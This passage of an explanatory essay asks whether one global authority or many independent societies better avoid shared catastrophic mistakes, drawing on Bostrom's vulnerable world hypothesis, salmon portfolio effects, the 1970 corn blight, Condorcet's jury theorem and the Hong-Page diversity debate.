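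- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out seriously illegal acts.
- No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He argues for global governance by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe, and restricting only certain technologies can delay some dangers but can't remove them permanently. Making people less destructive would not help enough either. Halving the number who would use such a weapon might reduce the risk from individuals by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person with a very powerful weapon might be enough to cause the disaster.

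Intensive policing could stop individuals from causing a catastrophe. Bostrom describes everyone wearing a device that uploads video and sound for computers to examine, and calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. But if a single malicious release could kill billions, one country that refused to police its citizens would leave every other country exposed. Policing within states also would not stop states from attacking one another. For both reasons, Bostrom concludes that stabilising the world against the full range of possible black balls would also require effective global governance.

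Some black balls would devastate even a well-coordinated world. Bostrom includes among them technologies with a hidden danger, which everyone would agree to use because the benefits seemed to outweigh the harms. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. A world authority could have made the same mistake, though without a rival it might have spent more time checking.

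### Whether a world government would lower the total risk

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also does not say whether global governance would be good overall, only that the hypothesis provides a reason in its favour, roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

A government strong enough to prevent these disasters could also cause others. Let p be the chance that a black ball would otherwise destroy civilisation, s the share of such disasters that the government would prevent, and g the chance that the government itself would cause an equally bad outcome. Roughly, the government lowers the total risk only if ps is greater than g. If p is 20 per cent and s is 50 per cent, g has to be below 10 per cent.

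Critics have several reasons to think g could be high. The government must stay in power to prevent anything, which gives it a motive to crush opponents and suppress inventions that might create new centres of wealth. It may also want terrible weapons of its own. Bostrom himself suggests that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone trying to break away. States have killed millions of their own people, and under a global government nobody could flee to a neighbouring country.

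Having the power to solve a problem also doesn't guarantee that a government will use it. Many states could stop subsidising fossil fuels within their own borders, but they keep the subsidies because they please influential groups. A world government would face the same groups, or larger ones, which weakens the case for s being high.

Critics add that free invention might produce vaccines or protective equipment that make an engineered virus manageable, and that many independent researchers are more likely to find them than one cautious ministry. This is a good argument about discovery, a best-actor case. But a vaccine discovered on the same day as the virus could still arrive far too late, because somebody must manufacture it and get it to billions of people, whereas the virus may need only one release.

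Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but recoils from Bostrom's remedy, citing the Stasi and the KGB. He asks whether people could design surveillance with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave present liberties intact. Existing systems rarely have much outside oversight or divide the work among bodies with different motives, which he finds encouraging because obvious improvements remain untried. If such a design worked, it would lower g without giving up much of s. Nielsen offers it as a direction for research and doesn't claim to know how to build it.

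This reply shows that proving the world vulnerable would not be enough to justify a world government. It can't establish that global governance would be a mistake, because nobody can estimate p, s or g with any confidence. Bodies with authority over only one or two dangerous technologies might also still be justified, since they would presumably have a lower g.

### Any one may approve, or all must

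In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz provide a simple way to decide how many independent approvals a project should need. They compare a *polyarchy*, in which any one unit may approve a project, with a *hierarchy*, in which every unit must. In a market, for example, a second firm may take up a good idea that the first has rejected. Sah and Stiglitz (1984) observe in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that when a single agency decides, an idea it rejects remains unused. A second firm may also take up a bad idea that the first has rejected, whereas a single agency's rejection would stop it.

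If two units each independently approve a project with probability a, a polyarchy of the two approves it with probability a(2 − a) and a hierarchy with probability a². The table applies these formulas and three variations to units that approve 80 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones.

| Who must approve | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| A single unit | 80% | 20% |
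| Either of two units (polyarchy) | 96% | 36% |
| Both of two units (hierarchy) | 64% | 4% |
| A majority of three units | 90% | 10% |
| Either of two hierarchies of two units each | 87% | 8% |

The polyarchy accepts 32 percentage points more of the good projects than the hierarchy and 32 points more of the bad. These are the projects that only one of the two units approves, which the polyarchy accepts and the hierarchy rejects. At these approval rates, the polyarchy does better if the total potential gain from good projects is larger than the total potential loss from bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the two systems perform equally well. If a bad project does a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good, the hierarchy does better unless more than 99 per cent of projects are good.

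Both extremes work badly when there are many units. If any one of ten units can approve a project, 89 per cent of bad projects get through, and if all ten must approve it, only 11 per cent of good ones do. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, therefore examine committees that can require any number of votes, from one to all, to approve a project. Majority rule is best when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and the expected gains from good projects equal the expected losses from bad ones. The committee should require more votes as bad projects become more common or more harmful. An organisation with enough layers of hierarchy and polyarchy could make almost perfect decisions, but the cost of reviewing each project would rise steeply.

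A plural world is naturally a polyarchy, since any society can go ahead by itself. But a singleton isn't automatically a hierarchy in this sense. If one office makes all its decisions, it has the same error rates as a single unit, and adding a second office helps only if that office judges independently.

Sah and Stiglitz also consider what happens when leaders choose their successors. In their polyarchy, each leader chooses one successor, while in their hierarchy the head chooses both the next head and the next subordinate. Two competent or two incompetent leaders are therefore more likely to hold office together in the hierarchy. They conclude that any society that dislikes risk should prefer the polyarchy if the two systems perform equally well on average.

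They argue that a hierarchy can do worse than a polyarchy, even though it could decentralise itself. A central authority with the right to intervene, they say, is also obliged to intervene when circumstances call for it, and must gather the information to do so. It becomes equivalent to a polyarchy only if it firmly commits to leaving the units alone.

### Which decisions to centralise

A single authority is most needed for decisions in which one actor could do irreversible harm to everybody, such as whether to build weapons that could end civilisation, release organisms that spread by themselves, or alter the whole atmosphere. Wrongly approving one of these would do far more harm than wrongly refusing it, and if many actors decided independently, one of them would eventually make that mistake even if all of them meant well.

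Most other decisions are better left to many independent actors. Societies can try different crops, schools, taxes and medical treatments, and copy whatever works. Whether a decision belongs in this group depends more on how far a mistake can spread than on how severe the harm is. The water additive from the earlier example belongs here, even though the infertility it caused was permanent, because it harmed only the societies that adopted it, and a society could protect its own people by refusing it.

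A common authority should limit total greenhouse emissions, and each society should choose how to stay within its share. Other projects should begin with independent actors and pass to a common authority partway through. For example, many laboratories should search for a vaccine, but if one of them develops a vaccine that spreads from person to person, the common authority should decide whether to release it, rather than that laboratory or its government.

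A short list of decisions therefore gives defenders of a singleton their best case against premise 4, which says that a single procedure's other advantages do not make up for its shared mistakes. That list supports an authority with narrow powers much better than one that governs everything. Even a narrow authority would have to bind states that did not want to join, and voluntary agreements usually fail to do that.

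It would also have to avoid rejecting actions that are needed. Requiring several approvals makes sense when doing nothing is safe. But if the planet were warming so fast that only sulphate particles could save it, the hierarchy of two in the table would still reject using them 36 per cent of the time.

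## What ecology and crop monocultures show about shared failure

Where mistakes stay contained, having many societies protects humanity only if they don't all fail at once. Nobody can measure how closely the failures of civilisations are correlated, but biologists have long records for fish and crops. In some cases, hundreds of populations went through the same bad year and enough of them did well, while in others the crops across a whole country shared one hidden weakness.

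### Different responses to the same conditions

Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, examined the insurance hypothesis, the idea that the more species an ecosystem has, the better the chance that some will keep functioning when others fail. This can hold even when all the species live in the same place and face the same weather, as long as they respond to it differently.

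Suppose one grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and another grass does the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally common, each grass averages 6 tonnes. A field split evenly between them yields 6 tonnes every year. If the grass that suits the year also spreads at the other's expense, the average rises above 6, up to a maximum of 10. *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes* calls the steadier yield a buffering effect and the higher average a performance-enhancing effect. The two can conflict, because a long run of wet years might eliminate the dry-year grass. Societies that all copied the most successful one would similarly risk losing alternatives they would need if conditions changed.

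*The portfolio effect in a small-scale fishery* describes an estuary where salinity largely determines which fish are abundant. Different species tolerate different levels of salt, so people who catch several species have steadier catches. Their incomes are steadier still, apparently because the prices of different fish also don't rise and fall together.

A shock such as a plague or a collapse in trade could therefore reach every society in the same year without ruining all of them, if they had prepared for it differently.

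### Salmon in Alaska and California

Ecologists call this steadying of a total the portfolio effect, after the mathematics of investment. They often cite the sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska. Salmon return to breed where they hatched, so each population adapts to its own stream or lake. Populations also differ in how many years they spend in fresh water and at sea, so a bad year does not hit all of them at the same stage of life.

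In *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (2010), Daniel Schindler and colleagues estimated that if the bay's several hundred populations were one uniform population, annual returns would be 2.2 times as variable and managers would have to close the fishery ten times as often. They used five decades of data on the number, age and timing of the fish, according to Scientific American.

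By the formula for the effective number, only about five fully independent populations of equal size would make the total 2.2 times steadier than a single one. Bristol Bay needs several hundred to be that steady, because its populations partly rise and fall together. But even an effective number of about five prevents most closures, since the fishery closes only in the very worst years.

Carlson and Satterthwaite's *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex* describes California's Central Valley, where much of the effect has gone. Dams cut salmon off from many of their breeding grounds, and the authorities set up five hatcheries to compensate. The hatcheries exchanged fish for years, and many hatchery fish strayed into other rivers. The autumn-run Chinook salmon of the different rivers are now genetically indistinguishable. In a 52-year record, the rivers' returns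 were more closely correlated in the last 25 years than in the first 25. In 2008 managers closed the fishery for the first time in its 157-year history. The record doesn't prove that lost variety caused the collapse, but there was less variety left to soften it.

The relative size of the populations also matters. Carlson and Satterthwaite measured variability by dividing the standard deviation of each river's returns by their average. Pooling the five rivers of the Sacramento basin made returns 38 per cent steadier than those of a typical single river. For five independent rivers of equal size, the figure would have been 55 per cent. Adding four rivers from the San Joaquin basin improved this by only 2 per cent. The San Joaquin's returns varied largely independently of the Sacramento's, but the Sacramento usually had about ten times as many fish. Similarly, if one bloc held nine-tenths of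 humanity, the independence of everyone else would do little to steady humanity's overall fortunes, though it could still determine whether humanity survived at all.

Salmon populations in the Snake River, in the north-western United States, changed in a similar way to those in California's rivers. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010) found, in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, that more than 90 per cent of the Snake River's Chinook populations became more synchronised with one another over 40 years, while Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no such trend. Hatchery breeding in the Snake River basin increased over the same period, though that doesn't establish that the hatcheries were responsible. Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues, in *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America*, calculated that 87 per cent of the variance in the river's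 total came from populations rising and falling together. The populations remained separate but fluctuated more alike, as countries' fortunes might if they all adopted the same institutions.

### The corn blight of 1970

In 1970, nearly all American corn farmers were growing plants with the same fatal weakness, even though many independent decision-makers had shaped the crop. Competing companies bred the seed from many different inbred lines, and hundreds of thousands of farmers chose what to plant.

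The weakness came from a way of saving labour. To produce hybrid seed, a company crosses two inbred lines and has to stop one of them from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which carry the pollen. Then breeders found corn that produced no working pollen. As the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) explains, companies no longer had to detassel one of the parents. The trait, called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, lies outside the cell nucleus, in material that a plant inherits from its mother, so breeders could give it to many different lines while leaving most of their other genes alone. By 1970 about 85 to 90 per cent of American corn had this cytoplasm, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

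Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had until then done little damage in the United States. But a new strain, race T, produced a toxin that harmed corn with the Texas cytoplasm, and the strain attacked only that corn, according to the PlantwisePlus Knowledge Bank's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus (southern leaf spot)*. Don Duvick, chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known about this susceptibility when they adopted the cytoplasm.

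In 1969 farmers saw unusual damage in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa. Between late February and June 1970, race T spread through Florida, Georgia and the rest of the south-east. Moist winds then carried enormous numbers of spores north into the Corn Belt, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. The estimated average yield fell from 83.1 bushels an acre in July to 71.7 in December. Many fields lost almost everything. Bauer puts the national loss at roughly 15 per cent, or 700 million bushels, though drought caused part of that.

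The share of the crop lost was far smaller than the share that was susceptible. An epidemic needs a susceptible plant, a virulent strain and suitable weather, and the weather varied from place to place. Drought in the western Corn Belt hurt yields there but also held back the fungus. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's yield with the yield expected from earlier years, and finds heavy losses in the south-east but stable or higher yields in the north and west. Most American corn shared the same genetic susceptibility, but differences between regions provided much of the protection that genetic variety would have.

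Pataky (2020) says that by late summer plant pathologists had identified the cause and a likely remedy by experiment. Seed companies had to go back to corn with normal cytoplasm and, as AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts, to pulling off tassels. They couldn't produce enough resistant seed for the following spring, and the fungus survived the winter. In 1971 about 55 per cent of the acreage that Bauer's team surveyed had slight or mild infection, but only about 5 per cent had severe infection, and the country harvested a record yield. Bauer attributes this mainly to a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August. By 1972 the replacement seed was available. The country recovered partly because breeders had kept the older kind of corn, and partly because the weather held back the disease during the year they needed to multiply that corn.

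Sources disagree about whether anyone blundered. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, blames excessive reliance on the Texas cytoplasm and notes that scientists had found the new strain in the Philippines as early as 1961. In the spring of 1970 the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that corn hybrids from many different inbred lines still shared the same cytoplasm, but farmers were about to plant that year's seed. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky consequence of a useful technology, and praises the public research that ended it. The disagreement makes little difference to the argument about correlated error, because the seed companies relied on a false belief about what the cytoplasm did, and such a belief spreads at least as widely when it is reasonable as when it is careless.

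Competition failed to preserve variety here because it gave each company a reason to adopt the same cheap method, and no company had to consider what would happen if all its rivals adopted it too.

### Why Ireland starved and America didn't

In 1845 another disease, late blight, reached Ireland's potatoes. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of earlier potatoes, so plants of the same variety are genetic copies of one another, and the Irish poor depended heavily on one variety, the Lumper. About a million people died in the famine that followed. Sidik reports in *Next pandemic could strike crops not people* that the blight of 1970 destroyed more calories than the Irish blight, but Americans did not starve.

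Americans had other crops, stored grain and money. Poor Irish families had little besides potatoes, and Ireland produced grain they couldn't afford. Late blight also ruined potatoes in other parts of Europe, where far fewer people died. Whether a shared failure becomes a catastrophe therefore depends on what it leaves intact. A singleton that made a serious error in agriculture might still have sound schools, laboratories and reserves to help repair the damage, but an error that damaged all of these at once would leave much less for recovery.

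### How uniformity can create its own attacker

Growing only one kind of wheat doesn't make a late frost more likely, but if that wheat can't stand frost, a country can lose its whole crop at once. With pests, uniformity can also help produce the threat itself. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains that in a monoculture a pest has to overcome only one set of genes. A mutant fungus that can attack only a rare variety soon runs out of food, but if it can attack a variety that covers half a continent, its descendants have almost unlimited food and many chances to evolve further.

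Breeders used resistance genes to protect potatoes from late blight and wheat from stem rust, but new strains of these diseases repeatedly evolved, and some of the resistant varieties succumbed. Although the plants hadn't changed, growing them widely had favoured whichever strains could attack them.

Race T probably involved both dangers. It had already appeared in the Philippines by 1961, so American fields may not have created it, but they allowed it to multiply across a continent when it might otherwise have remained rare and local.

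Variety helps against such an enemy only if the plants differ in their susceptibility to it. American chestnuts were genetically varied, but they shared a susceptibility to the fungus that virtually destroyed the species. The National Research Council calls such cases unusual. Conversely, a crop can be uniform in most respects and still be safe.

One way to make a monoculture safe is to give its single variety several resistance genes at once. If one spore in a million could overcome any one gene, and the mutations were independent, only one in 10¹⁸ could overcome all three genes in a set of three. Certain combinations of genes protected wheat for much longer than single genes had, and the National Research Council reported in 1993 that the United States had had no widespread stem-rust epidemic since the late 1950s. This is the best agricultural case for a well-defended single global decision-maker,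 which might likewise rely on several independent safeguards instead of many societies. However, breeders can only stack defences against diseases they know about, so nobody would have added a gene against race T before it was discovered.

Another way is to mix varieties in the field, so that a spore leaving a susceptible plant often lands on a resistant one. Youyong Zhu and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, tested this with thousands of farmers in Yunnan, China. The farmers planted a valuable sticky rice, susceptible to a fungal disease called rice blast, among rows of resistant hybrid rice. The sticky rice yielded 89 per cent more than when grown alone, and blast was 94 per cent less severe. By the end of the two-year programme, farmers had stopped spraying against blast.

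Few mixtures do as well as Yunnan's. Reiss and Drinkwater (2018), in *Cultivar mixtures*, combined 91 studies of various crops and found that mixtures yielded 2.2 per cent more on average than their component varieties grown separately. The benefit was larger where disease was severe. Conditions in Yunnan favoured mixing because disease was severe and a very susceptible variety grew beside resistant ones, so farmers should normally expect a smaller benefit.

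In Japan's Niigata Prefecture, central planners introduced diversity into the rice crop. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how breeders converted the popular Koshihikari variety into a set of nearly identical lines with different resistance to blast, a fungal disease. Farmers planted the mixture on 94,000 hectares in 2005. Researchers monitored which strains of the fungus were spreading and changed the seed mixture to match. Customers still got uniform rice, even though the crop's resistance varied and changed over time. The planners could do this because they knew which disease threatened the crop and which genes gave resistance to it.

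### Governments and the things that prey on them

A uniform policy can spread the harm from an ordinary misfortune, much as a uniform crop does. If every province stores the same small reserve of grain, a bad harvest will exhaust all the reserves together. The water additive is another example, since nobody was trying to exploit it.

Uniform crops breed pests and diseases adapted to them, and the same problem arises for governments only where people adapt to them, as tax evaders, corrupt officials, lobbyists and would-be dictators do. A loophole in a world tax code would let people hide vastly more money than a loophole in one country's code, so accountants would search harder for it. Anyone with a method of rigging elections that worked everywhere could win control of the whole world. In a world of many independent governments, the same people would have to defeat many different systems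 or settle for one.

The earlier condition for a singleton to be safer treated its rate of fatal error as fixed. If attackers try harder as the prize grows, a constitution that has kept a medium-sized country safe for two centuries might be much less safe when it governs everybody. Its record would be weak evidence of safety at that scale, just as resisting rust on a few small farms is weak evidence that a wheat variety would resist it when planted everywhere.

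The analogy has limits. A fungus evolves blindly and a breeder may need years to respond, whereas a legislature can sometimes close a loophole in weeks. A world authority could also fund far better defences than any one state. Separate states also give attackers places to hide, which separate varieties of wheat do not. Tax havens, for example, exist because there are many tax codes. So the danger of a government breeding its own attackers is real, but smaller and less certain than the danger of everyone sharing the same false belief.

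### One plant, many bets

Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert of Arizona and northern Mexico show that variation can come from a single source. When rain falls, only some of a plant's seeds germinate, while the rest lie dormant in the soil, sometimes for years. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* defines as reducing the variance in reproductive success even though this lowers the average.

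Theorists worked out in the 1960s why this helps, as *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* recounts. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. In a good year each seed that germinates leaves ten new seeds, and in a bad year it leaves none. Nine-tenths of dormant seeds survive each year. If every seed germinates, the population multiplies by an average of five per year, but the first bad year wipes it out.

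If half the seeds stay dormant, a good year multiplies the population by 5.45 and a bad year by 0.45. The average multiplier is only 2.95, but over one good and one bad year the population multiplies by 5.45 × 0.45, or about 2.45, which is growth of roughly 57 per cent a year. Because growth compounds, a single year that multiplies the population by zero erases all earlier growth. In this example, the best share to germinate is about 45 per cent.

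The plant can produce seeds that behave differently without predicting the weather or varying their genes, so the seeds don't all depend on the same year for survival. This is evidence against premise 5, the claim that a single procedure can't obtain equal independence by varying itself. A singleton could similarly keep some provinces from using a promising technology without knowing what was wrong with it.

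Bet-hedging works because the weather, not the parent plant, determines which offspring survive. Drought kills the seedlings in a bad year and spares the dormant seeds. A singleton would normally evaluate its own experiments, deciding which provinces had succeeded and what should happen to them. If it believed that the additive was safe, it might treat the untreated provinces as failures because they had more disease, and end the experiment in its tenth year. To copy the desert plant, it would have to bind itself to leave those provinces alone until events showed whether the additive was safe, and let some of its own people suffer in the meantime.

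The seeds also differ only in when they germinate, so a fungus that killed every seed of that genotype, dormant or not, would make this variation useless. Natural selection set the share of seeds that stay dormant. Many lineages with different shares competed in the same desert, and those that kept too few seeds in reserve died out in the droughts. A singleton would have to decide for itself how much to hold in reserve, with no other lineage to replace it if it chose badly.

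## What collective judgement requires of its judges

Mathematics and experiments partly support the claim, often made by people who value variety, that many heads are better than one. But a world authority could also consult many heads, so the claim isn't automatically a reason to prefer many independent societies.

### Pooling judgements and spreading bets

Suppose 101 societies have each studied the water additive. If they vote and all do what the majority prefers, they are *pooling* their judgements to improve one common decision, which will be right or wrong for everybody. If each society instead acts on its own conclusion, so that some treat their water and others don't, they are *spreading bets*.

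Under a global vote, the country that refused the additive out of spite would be outvoted 100 to 1, and its people would become infertile along with everyone else. If it decided for itself, its refusal would save them, even though its reasoning was worthless. Pooling judgements works only if the judges have some insight, but letting them act independently can work even if they have none, as long as they make different mistakes.

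In *Making the Difference*, the social scientist Scott Page (2007) accepts that a varied workforce insures a firm in the way that a varied portfolio insures an investor, but he thinks the comparison misses a larger benefit, which is that colleagues can build on one another's ideas. If one engineer suggests splitting a welding task in two and another suggests gluing on some trim before the welding, the firm can also do both, so two ideas yield three options, and three ideas yield seven.

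None of this requires independent states. A singleton could put engineers from every continent in one room, or ask the whole world to vote on each important question. It might pool judgements better than states do, since a state mostly consults its own citizens. Even one person can gain a little accuracy by averaging several of their own guesses. Evidence that groups judge better than individuals therefore supports a well-advised singleton at least as strongly as it supports a plural world.

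### One hundred and one judges

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the best-known result about pooling in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, sets it out in modern form. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. The theorem has two premises:

- *Competence*: every judge has the same probability, p, of being right, and p is greater than one half.
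- *Independence*: whether one judge is right gives no information about whether any other judge is.

If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), with a probability that approaches certainty. Each judge is like a toss of a coin weighted toward the right answer. The wrong side may come up more often in a few tosses, but almost never in a great many.

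With 101 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the probability that at least 51 are right is:

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.98

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. On average about 61 judges are right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the majority is wrong only when the number of correct judges is at least roughly two standard deviations below average.

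If each judge were right only 40 per cent of the time, the same arithmetic would make the majority right about 2 per cent of the time. Unequal ability can also make the majority less reliable than its best judge. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time shared the decision with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 79 per cent of the time.

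Suppose the judges are 101 societies, each facing a choice in which the wrong option is fatal. If they vote and all obey the result, there is a 2 per cent chance that everybody dies. If each acts on its own judgement, about 40 will perish on average, but the chance that all of them do is less than one in 10⁴⁰. Voting therefore makes the average person much safer but greatly increases the risk of extinction. The same conflict arose in the comparison between a singleton's reliability and that of ordinary states, except that here the singleton is a good one that listens to everybody.

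### Evidence that misleads everyone

A secret ballot stops one judge's vote from influencing another's, but it doesn't make the votes independent in Condorcet's sense. Judges hear the same witnesses, use the same concepts and methods, and may sit in the same hot room. If one of them gets a case wrong, it is more likely that something misled them all.

Suppose the shared evidence is misleading in a fifth of cases. Each judge is right 70 per cent of the time when the evidence is good and 20 per cent of the time when it is misleading, so each judge's average competence is still 60 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6). The table compares majorities of such judges with majorities of fully independent ones.

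| Number of judges | Majority right if independent | Majority right if a fifth of cases mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

In small groups the shared evidence makes hardly any difference, because individual mistakes are the main problem. In a large group, individual mistakes cancel out but shared ones remain. A group of 101 judges almost always reaches the right answer when the evidence is good and the wrong one when it is bad. It does only about as well as 17 independent judges of the same average competence, and adding a million more judges would not help.

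A majority verdict can be less reliable than the individual judges. If the evidence were misleading in half of all cases, and judges were right 90 per cent of the time with good evidence and 30 per cent of the time with misleading evidence, each judge would be right 60 per cent of the time. But the majority of a very large group would be right only half the time.

In the 1990s Krishna Ladha studied such dependent votes through the correlation between each pair of voters, and argued that free speech helps keep these correlations low. *Jury Theorems* credits him with showing in 1995 that majorities decide better as votes become more independent. Cantelli's inequality is a standard bound on how far a quantity is likely to fall below its average. It implies that the majority of a very large group is sure to be at least as reliable as a single member if the correlation is no higher than (p − ½)²/p².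 For judges who are right 60 per cent of the time, that is about 0.03. The correlation in the table's example is about 0.17, so the bound gives no guarantee there, although the majority does do better than a single judge.

Kaniovski (2008) proves that, in one model of positively correlated votes, adding members to a jury can make it less reliable until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more makes it more reliable.

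Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that Condorcet's two premises, that judges err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, almost never hold together. One can restore independence by sorting cases according to everything the judges have in common. Among cases with honest witnesses, for example, one judge's error may give no clue about another's. But the finer the sorting, the surer it is that most judges will be wrong in some groups of cases, such as those with convincing liars, and the competence premise then fails. If the cases are left unsorted, competence is plausible but independence fails.

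Their remedy is to weaken the competence premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a theorem under which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups." Judges may be wrong more often than right in some circumstances, provided that circumstances which raise their chance of being right above one half by a given amount are at least as common as those which lower it below one half by the same amount. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. The example above doesn't quite satisfy this condition, because judges fall to 20 per cent in some cases and never rise to 80 per cent in others, but the same limit applies. The evidence is good 80 per cent of the time, so no crowd can be right more often than that.

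Getting past this limit requires new evidence. If doctors each run their own test on a patient, each additional doctor adds a test as well as an opinion. Their majority could become almost infallible if nothing distorted all the tests together, though *Jury Theorems* warns that some peculiarity of the patient's body might do so. Societies that make different choices can supply such evidence. They could vote repeatedly on the additive's original trials without discovering that it causes infertility, but a country that left its water untreated would provide the missing comparison within a generation, even if nobody there had intended an experiment.

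### Page's diversity prediction theorem

When judges estimate a number instead of voting, their diversity has an exact value. Let the truth be t, let the guesses be x₁ to xₙ, and let their average be m. Each person's error splits into two parts:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The middle term is 2(m − t) times the average of (xᵢ − m), which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is:

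average of (xᵢ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − m)² + (m − t)²

The left side is the average individual error, and the first term on the right, the variance of the guesses, measures their diversity. Rearranging gives Page's diversity prediction theorem:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Suppose three people guess 80, 110 and 125 when the truth is 100. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The mean guess is 105, and the squared distances from it are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. The theorem gives a collective error of 375 − 350 = 25, which matches the squared error of the mean guess, (105 − 100)² = 25.

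If the first person had guessed 120 instead of 80, everyone would have been just as accurate, but all three would have guessed too high. Diversity falls to about 39 and the collective error rises to about 336, so the average misses by 18 instead of 5.

Page applies the theorem to seven forecasts of the order in which American football teams would pick new players in 2005. The average individual error was 137.3 and the diversity was 102.9, which leaves a collective error of 34.4, compared with 75 for the best single forecaster. The theorem guarantees only that a crowd's error will never exceed the average error of its members, not that the crowd will beat its best member, as it did here.

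Page concludes that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability". That is true in the equation but could mislead as advice, because diversity and individual error don't change independently. Adding a fourth guess of 200 to the original three would raise the diversity from 350 to about 1,955, but it would raise the average individual error even more, so the collective error would jump from 25 to about 827. Diversity improves a pooled estimate when people miss in opposite directions, but a wild guess can easily make the estimate worse.

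### Whether diversity can beat ability

Page and the economist Lu Hong made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a team picked at random from a varied population of capable problem-solvers could do better than a team of the best individuals. They argued that the best individuals tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* notes that people have cited this finding to the US Supreme Court in support of diversity in the armed forces, and that some theorists have used it to argue against expertise.

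Their evidence included a computer simulation in which solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 20, tried in a fixed order, which made 6,840 possible solvers. A solver looked ahead by each length in turn, moved if the value there was higher, and stopped when none of its steps helped. A team of ten solvers chosen at random usually found higher values than a team of the ten that had done best alone.

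Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Page summarises in four conditions. The problem must be hard enough that no solver always finds the best answer. All the solvers must be reasonably capable. Whenever the group's answer is not the best, at least one member must be able to improve it. The teams must be fairly large and come from a large population.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), replied that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has four possible answers and three solvers, and the whole group does no better than its best member. The error disappears if no two answers have the same value. The corrected theorem is trivial, in her view, because it assumes that no solver can always succeed alone and that all of them together always can.

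Thompson explains the rest of the proof with dice. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six faces, so a random team of fifty will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always find the best answer. Ten thousand throws will include the best solver more than fifty times, so the fifty "best" will all be copies of that solver. Under the theorem's assumptions, fifty copies do no better than one. The result therefore compares a team that includes every solver with a team of clones, and Thompson says it has no bearing on whom a real employer should hire.

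Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed its explanation. When she built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median random team. She concluded that the simulation illustrated the value of randomness, which computer scientists had known for decades. She also pointed out that the measure only counts differences between lists of numbers, so one could just as well call it hostility and conclude that hostility trumps ability.

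The replies are divided. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant and says that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, but it accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. *Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Framework* (2023) agrees with her and proves simple versions of the theorem that need no probability. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show whether or when it does.

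The corrected theorem is trivial but true, and it shows that a diverse group needs, for every bad answer it might settle on, at least one member who can find a better one. Hong and Page assume this condition. American seed companies did not meet it in 1970. They differed in many ways, but nearly all relied on the Texas cytoplasm. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend a plural world would first have to show that its societies share no blind spot, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to help establish.

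### When judges hear one another

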